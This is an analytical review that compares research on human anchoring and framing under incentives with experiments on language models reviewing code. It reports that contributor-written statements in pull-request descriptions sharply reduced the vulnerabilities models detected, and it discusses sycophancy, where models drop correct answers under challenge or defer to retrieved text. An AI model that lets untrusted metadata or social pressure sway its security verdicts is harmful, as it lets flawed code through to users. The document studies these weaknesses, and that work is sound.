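A warning can help people only if they want to correct the bias, which is one of Wilson and Brekke's four conditions for a successful correction. Caring more about being right made little difference in most experiments on anchors and framing, although this condition implies that it should make people harder to mislead.

An operator can tell a language model that mistakes have serious consequences or let it reason for longer, and training may have inclined the model to agree with people. Each of these could affect the model's judgments in some of the ways that motivation affects people's, even though the model earns no salary and has no career to protect.

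### Paying people to resist an anchor

In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested 1,236 college students in Nairobi for anchoring and three other biases. They offered the students no incentive, a standard laboratory payment, or a payment 100 times as large, which was more than a month's income. The largest payment made students take 40% longer to respond, which suggests they were trying harder, but their performance improved very slightly or not at all.

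*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants, also found that incentives had little or no effect on anchoring when the experimenter supplied the anchor. Debiasing reduced anchoring, so a debiasing technique seems to help people more than an incentive does.

Epley and Gilovich argued in *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* (2005) that whether effort helps depends on where the anchor comes from. Someone asked when George Washington became president might start from 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, and count forward. This adjustment is deliberate and may stop too soon, so trying harder could help. They argued that a number supplied by someone else instead brings to mind facts that fit it. In their two experiments, payments and warnings affected answers when people started from their own anchors, but not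 when the anchor was supplied.

Smith and Norris failed to replicate the result for warnings, which came from 48 people at a train station near Boston. Among their 599 participants, the warning slightly increased adjustment in one sample, made no difference in another and reduced it in the third. In *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024) ran three more replications with 657 people and found no evidence that warnings changed either type of anchoring.

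*The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment* (Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson, 2010) offers a different explanation of why paying people for accuracy so often fails to reduce anchoring. Suppose someone considers the number 500,000 and then guesses that a buffalo has 520,000 hairs. If they are then offered money for accuracy, they have no good reason to move further from 500,000, because the true number could just as easily be lower than their guess. In the paper's experiments, motivating people to be accurate moved their estimates further from the anchor when they were sure which way to adjust, but not when they were unsure. This was true both of anchors people were given and of anchors they came up with themselves.

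The metastudy found that information about direction also had little or no effect. This suggests that knowing the direction isn't enough without the motivation, but it doesn't refute Simmons and colleagues, whose claim is about the two together.

A human code reviewer who learns only that a description may have influenced them is in a similar position to the person guessing about buffaloes. A bonus for accuracy wouldn't help them work out whether to become more suspicious or less, but rereading the code might, if they know what to look for.

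### Thinking harder about a framed choice

If framing effects come from careless reading, more thought should remove them. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, tested this with 365 Princeton students and seven framing problems. They asked half of the students to give reasons for their choices, and measured every student's "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking.

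LeBoeuf and Shafir found that framing changed students' answers to all seven problems in their study. In the disease problem, 28% chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and 68% did when they were described as deaths. The researchers also ran 21 tests of whether giving reasons or enjoying thinking changed a framing effect. Only one was significant, about as many as chance would produce, and in that test framing had a stronger effect on the students who gave reasons.

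Asking people for reasons is a fairly weak remedy, since they can justify a choice by listing only the points in its favour. Listing the advantages and disadvantages of every option, as Almashat and colleagues' students did, may work better. Longer thought may also help somewhat. LeBoeuf and Shafir describe an experiment by Sieck and Yates in which giving reasons reduced the framing effect only after people had spent 50 minutes thinking about the problem. Even then, a gap of 18 percentage points remained.

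In a second study, 292 students answered both versions of two problems, separated by unrelated tasks. This time, students who scored high on need for cognition were more consistent. In the disease problem, 79% of them chose the same programme both times, compared with 65% of those who scored low. But the first version they saw had influenced both groups equally. The high scorers were better at noticing that the second version repeated the first, so they more often kept to a choice that framing had already affected.

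More thought therefore helped when people had a contradiction to notice, and there is none in a single version of the disease problem. A reviewer who reads a false assurance about visible code can notice that the claim and the code disagree, so effort has a better chance of helping there than these experiments suggest. If the claim is about a service the reviewer can't see, thinking about it for longer is unlikely to reveal that it's false.

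### Involvement and accountability

Caring about the outcome can even strengthen the framing effect. In two studies based on the disease problem, *The reversing influence of involvement on the framing effect* found a larger framing effect among highly involved people when the choice was emotional and about human lives, and a smaller one when the choice was more rational. Code review is presumably closer to the rational kind, although a description that stresses harm to users could make it more emotional.

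Accountability, which means having to justify a judgement to others, has mixed effects too. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews a large body of research and concludes that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or amplify it, depending on the conditions. This is plausibly because people who must answer to someone can either examine the evidence more closely or work out what that person wants to hear. For example, a reviewer who knows that the team lead is impatient to release a change has a motive to find it safe.

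### Telling a model what is at stake

Motivation can make people try harder, change which mistake they most want to avoid, and make one conclusion more attractive than another. The nearest counterparts in a model are the amount of reasoning it does, statements about consequences, and a trained tendency to agree.

Shahriar and colleagues added a sentence about consequences to the review request and tested two versions of it. One stressed the benefit of correctly clearing safe code, including fewer delays from false alarms, and the other stressed the damage a missed vulnerability could cause. The table shows detection rates for the C and C++ functions.

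| Model | No statement | Benefit of clearing safe code | Cost of a missed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91.3% | 54.0% | 90.3% |
| Llama 3.3 | 52.2% | 10.6% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 32.6% | 20.5% | 40.3% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 39.3% | 16.7% | 42.2% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 81.6% | 50.9% | 80.6% |
| GPT 5.2 | 90.1% | 69.1% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 53.5% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.7% | 73.6% | 93.5% |

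Stressing the benefit of clearing safe code lowered detection in every model, by 25.4 points on average. Stressing the harm of a missed flaw lowered it by only 0.2 points on average. False positives also fell by about 25 points with the first statement and hardly changed with the second, so stressing the benefit of clearing safe code mainly raised the threshold for flagging code.

Raising the threshold may be a sensible response to the request. Let *P* be the probability that a change is vulnerable, *L* the cost of a missed flaw and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Passing the change has an expected cost of *P* × *L*, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *P*) × *F*. A reviewer who wants to minimise the cost should flag the change when

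*P* > *F* / (*F* + *L*)

If a missed flaw is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the reviewer should flag anything with more than a 10% chance of being vulnerable. If it is only four times as bad, the cut-off rises to 20%. An operator who mentions the delays that false alarms cause implies that those delays matter, so a reviewer who then flags less code is doing roughly what the operator seems to want.

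This defence doesn't apply when the statement comes from the contributor, who has no right to set the team's priorities, so a reviewer that responds to statements about stakes also needs to consider whose stakes they describe. Shahriar and colleagues also put such a statement in the pull request description, and the models lost between 25% and 92% of the detections they had made without it.

On average, stressing the consequences of a missed flaw didn't lower the threshold, although the same reasoning implies that it should. Four of the models already flagged more than 80% of the vulnerable functions, which left them little room to flag more. Llama 3.3, DeepSeek and Qwen had plenty of room, yet their detection rates changed by −7, +8 and +3 points. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that models already associate security review with the danger of missing something, so the reminder adds nothing,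 whereas the consequences of delays are a new consideration. That seems likely, though they didn't test it.

The two statements, presented as a gain frame and a loss frame, concern different mistakes. A closer match to the disease problem would compare "catching flaws prevents breaches" with "missing flaws causes breaches". Without that comparison, the large gap could come from mentioning false alarms at all rather than from the difference between gains and losses.

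The experiment is also weak evidence about effort, because the models had to reply with a verdict and an explanation of at most ten words, and the prompt told them not to explain their thinking. High stakes made the students in Enke and colleagues' study take longer, but this format left the models little room to do anything similar.

### More reasoning

An operator can increase a model's reasoning directly, without giving it a reason to try harder. The results resemble those in people. Reasoning made one DeepSeek model flag more code but did not help it tell vulnerable functions from patched ones, and reasoning versions of models were no less prone to anchoring than ordinary ones. Jhaveri and colleagues' instructions to try the opposite improved performance on their puzzles, mainly in models that reasoned at length. Effort seems to help most when the model also has a procedure to follow.

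A preliminary experiment by Liu and Gao suggests why. They asked deepseek-chat to predict the output of short Python programs. Working step by step raised its accuracy from 88% to 98% on one set and from 89% to 100% on another. They then checked 337 of the model's statements about the programs' structure and found no errors.

When the same model audited C and C++ functions, its individual statements about the code were again nearly always correct. Its errors were omissions and poor judgements, and in several cases it gave up a correct judgement because a note contradicted it. More reasoning can correct a miscounted loop, but it doesn't necessarily change how much weight the model gives to a note. Liu and Gao also cite research showing that models generally fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. A code reviewer can get some of that feedback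 by comparing a claim with the code or running a test.

### A trained tendency to agree

Developers train models partly on human judgements of their answers, and people may prefer answers that agree with them. The resulting tendency to go along with a user's views is called sycophancy. Some of the studies that Liu and Gao summarise found that models often abandon a correct answer when someone challenges it, even with an invalid argument. Another, ClashEval, found that models replaced their own correct answer with incorrect information from retrieved text in more than 60% of cases, though less often when the error was implausible.

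A reviewer's agreement with the user shouldn't extend to a contributor, but the reviewer may not distinguish between them. Shahriar and colleagues point out that PR-Agent puts the contributor's title, branch name and description in the same user message as the diff. A model that tends to accept what the user says could treat all of that text as the user's.

A general tendency to agree can't explain everything, however. If it did, models would accept alarms as readily as assurances, but Liu and Gao found that they usually disputed false alarms more. The models in ClashEval also took some account of plausibility, which they wouldn't need to do if they were simply agreeing.

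Differences between models provide weak evidence that training matters. In Shahriar and colleagues' tests, the open models were about six times as susceptible to the author's reputation as the commercial ones, 2.4 times as susceptible to earlier verdicts and 1.7 times as susceptible to framing. But the two groups differ in much more than how their developers trained them to treat users. Comparing one model before and after a stage of training would be more informative. Shahriar and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Itzhak and colleagues that links cognitive biases to training on human feedback and to instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests.

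### Responses in the opposite direction

Some models shifted their judgments away from what the prompt told them. When it said that an automated analysis had marked the code as vulnerable, GPT 5.2's detection rate fell from 90% to 81%. The rate also fell from 70% to 60% on Java code and from 81% to 75% on Python code, so the effect wasn't limited to one dataset. GPT 5.2 also tended to find more flaws in code attributed to a security expert, but this effect is less certain because it was no longer significant when the researchers repeated the test three times on a smaller set.

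People also sometimes react against persuasion. When they feel that a forceful message threatens their freedom to decide, they move the other way to reassert it, which psychologists call reactance. GPT 5.2's response doesn't fit this very well. A person who resented being told what to conclude should also have become more suspicious when told the code was safe, but that message changed GPT 5.2's detection rate by only 0.25 points.

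Mistral Small 3's results look more like reactance in people. An explicit "vulnerable" verdict lowered its detection by 6 points, and an explicit "safe" verdict raised it by 3. When the prompt said only that the code had failed its pre-merge checks, detection rose by 12 points, and when it said the code had passed, detection fell by 9. The verdicts were blunter than the check results, but they also differed in content, so bluntness may not explain the reversal.

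GPT 5.2's response has a simpler possible explanation. When given no earlier verdict, it flagged 86% of the patched functions, so it must have flagged many without good evidence. Being told that the code contained a flaw may have led it to look for a definite one and pass the code when it found none. That would lower both detections and false positives, and false positives did fall from 86% to 78%. This would also resemble how Liu and Gao's models investigated and dismissed false alarms, except that many of the alarms here were true.

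The ten-word explanations are too short to show whether this happened, and Shahriar and colleagues say that the cause remains unexplained. Reactance, or defiance in response to pressure, is one of several possible causes of Claude Sonnet 4.6's worse results under warnings. It would be a better explanation if the results worsened as the warnings became more insistent without adding information. Even then, the results would show only that the model behaved similarly to people, not that it resented the pressure.

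### Whether models lack motivation

In people, motivation links effort to an outcome they care about. One reason to think models lack it is that, as far as anyone knows, a model loses nothing when it misses a vulnerability. When a prompt mentions costly delays, a model can follow the implied instruction to flag less without caring about the result, just as it can follow an instruction to answer in French.

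On the other hand, training favours some results over others and can leave a model with lasting tendencies, such as agreeing with users or trying to pass tests. If motivation means a stable disposition that directs behaviour towards certain results, these tendencies count as motivation whether or not the model feels anything. Experiments on people also rely largely on behaviour. Enke and colleagues measured how long students took and how well they did, and inferred from the longer times that the students were trying harder.

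The second meaning is enough to predict whether a remedy will work, so "models have no motivation" is a poor reason to dismiss all of the human evidence. But the human results may still not carry over. A large payment can make a person more careful, more anxious and slower all at once. With a model, an operator can mention stakes and allow more reasoning separately, and the two may have quite different effects.

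This separation makes several of the human findings easier to test in models. Following LeBoeuf and Shafir, researchers could test whether the framing effect shrinks as the model reasons for longer about the same code and metadata. Simmons and colleagues' account predicts that urging a model to be accurate will help more if the model is also told which way the metadata is likely to bias it. To test accountability, an operator could tell the model that someone will check its reasoning, and vary whether the model is also told that this person wants the change approved. If the verdict followed the checker's preference, that would suggest the model had learned in training to agree with people.

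Payment has no clear counterpart in a model. A prompt can promise a model money, but the model has no monthly income to compare it with and nothing to spend it on, so the promise is only another statement about stakes. The resentment in reactance and the worry about reputation that accountability can cause also lack a clear counterpart. An experiment can test how a model responds to words about these feelings, but no known measurement shows whether it has them.
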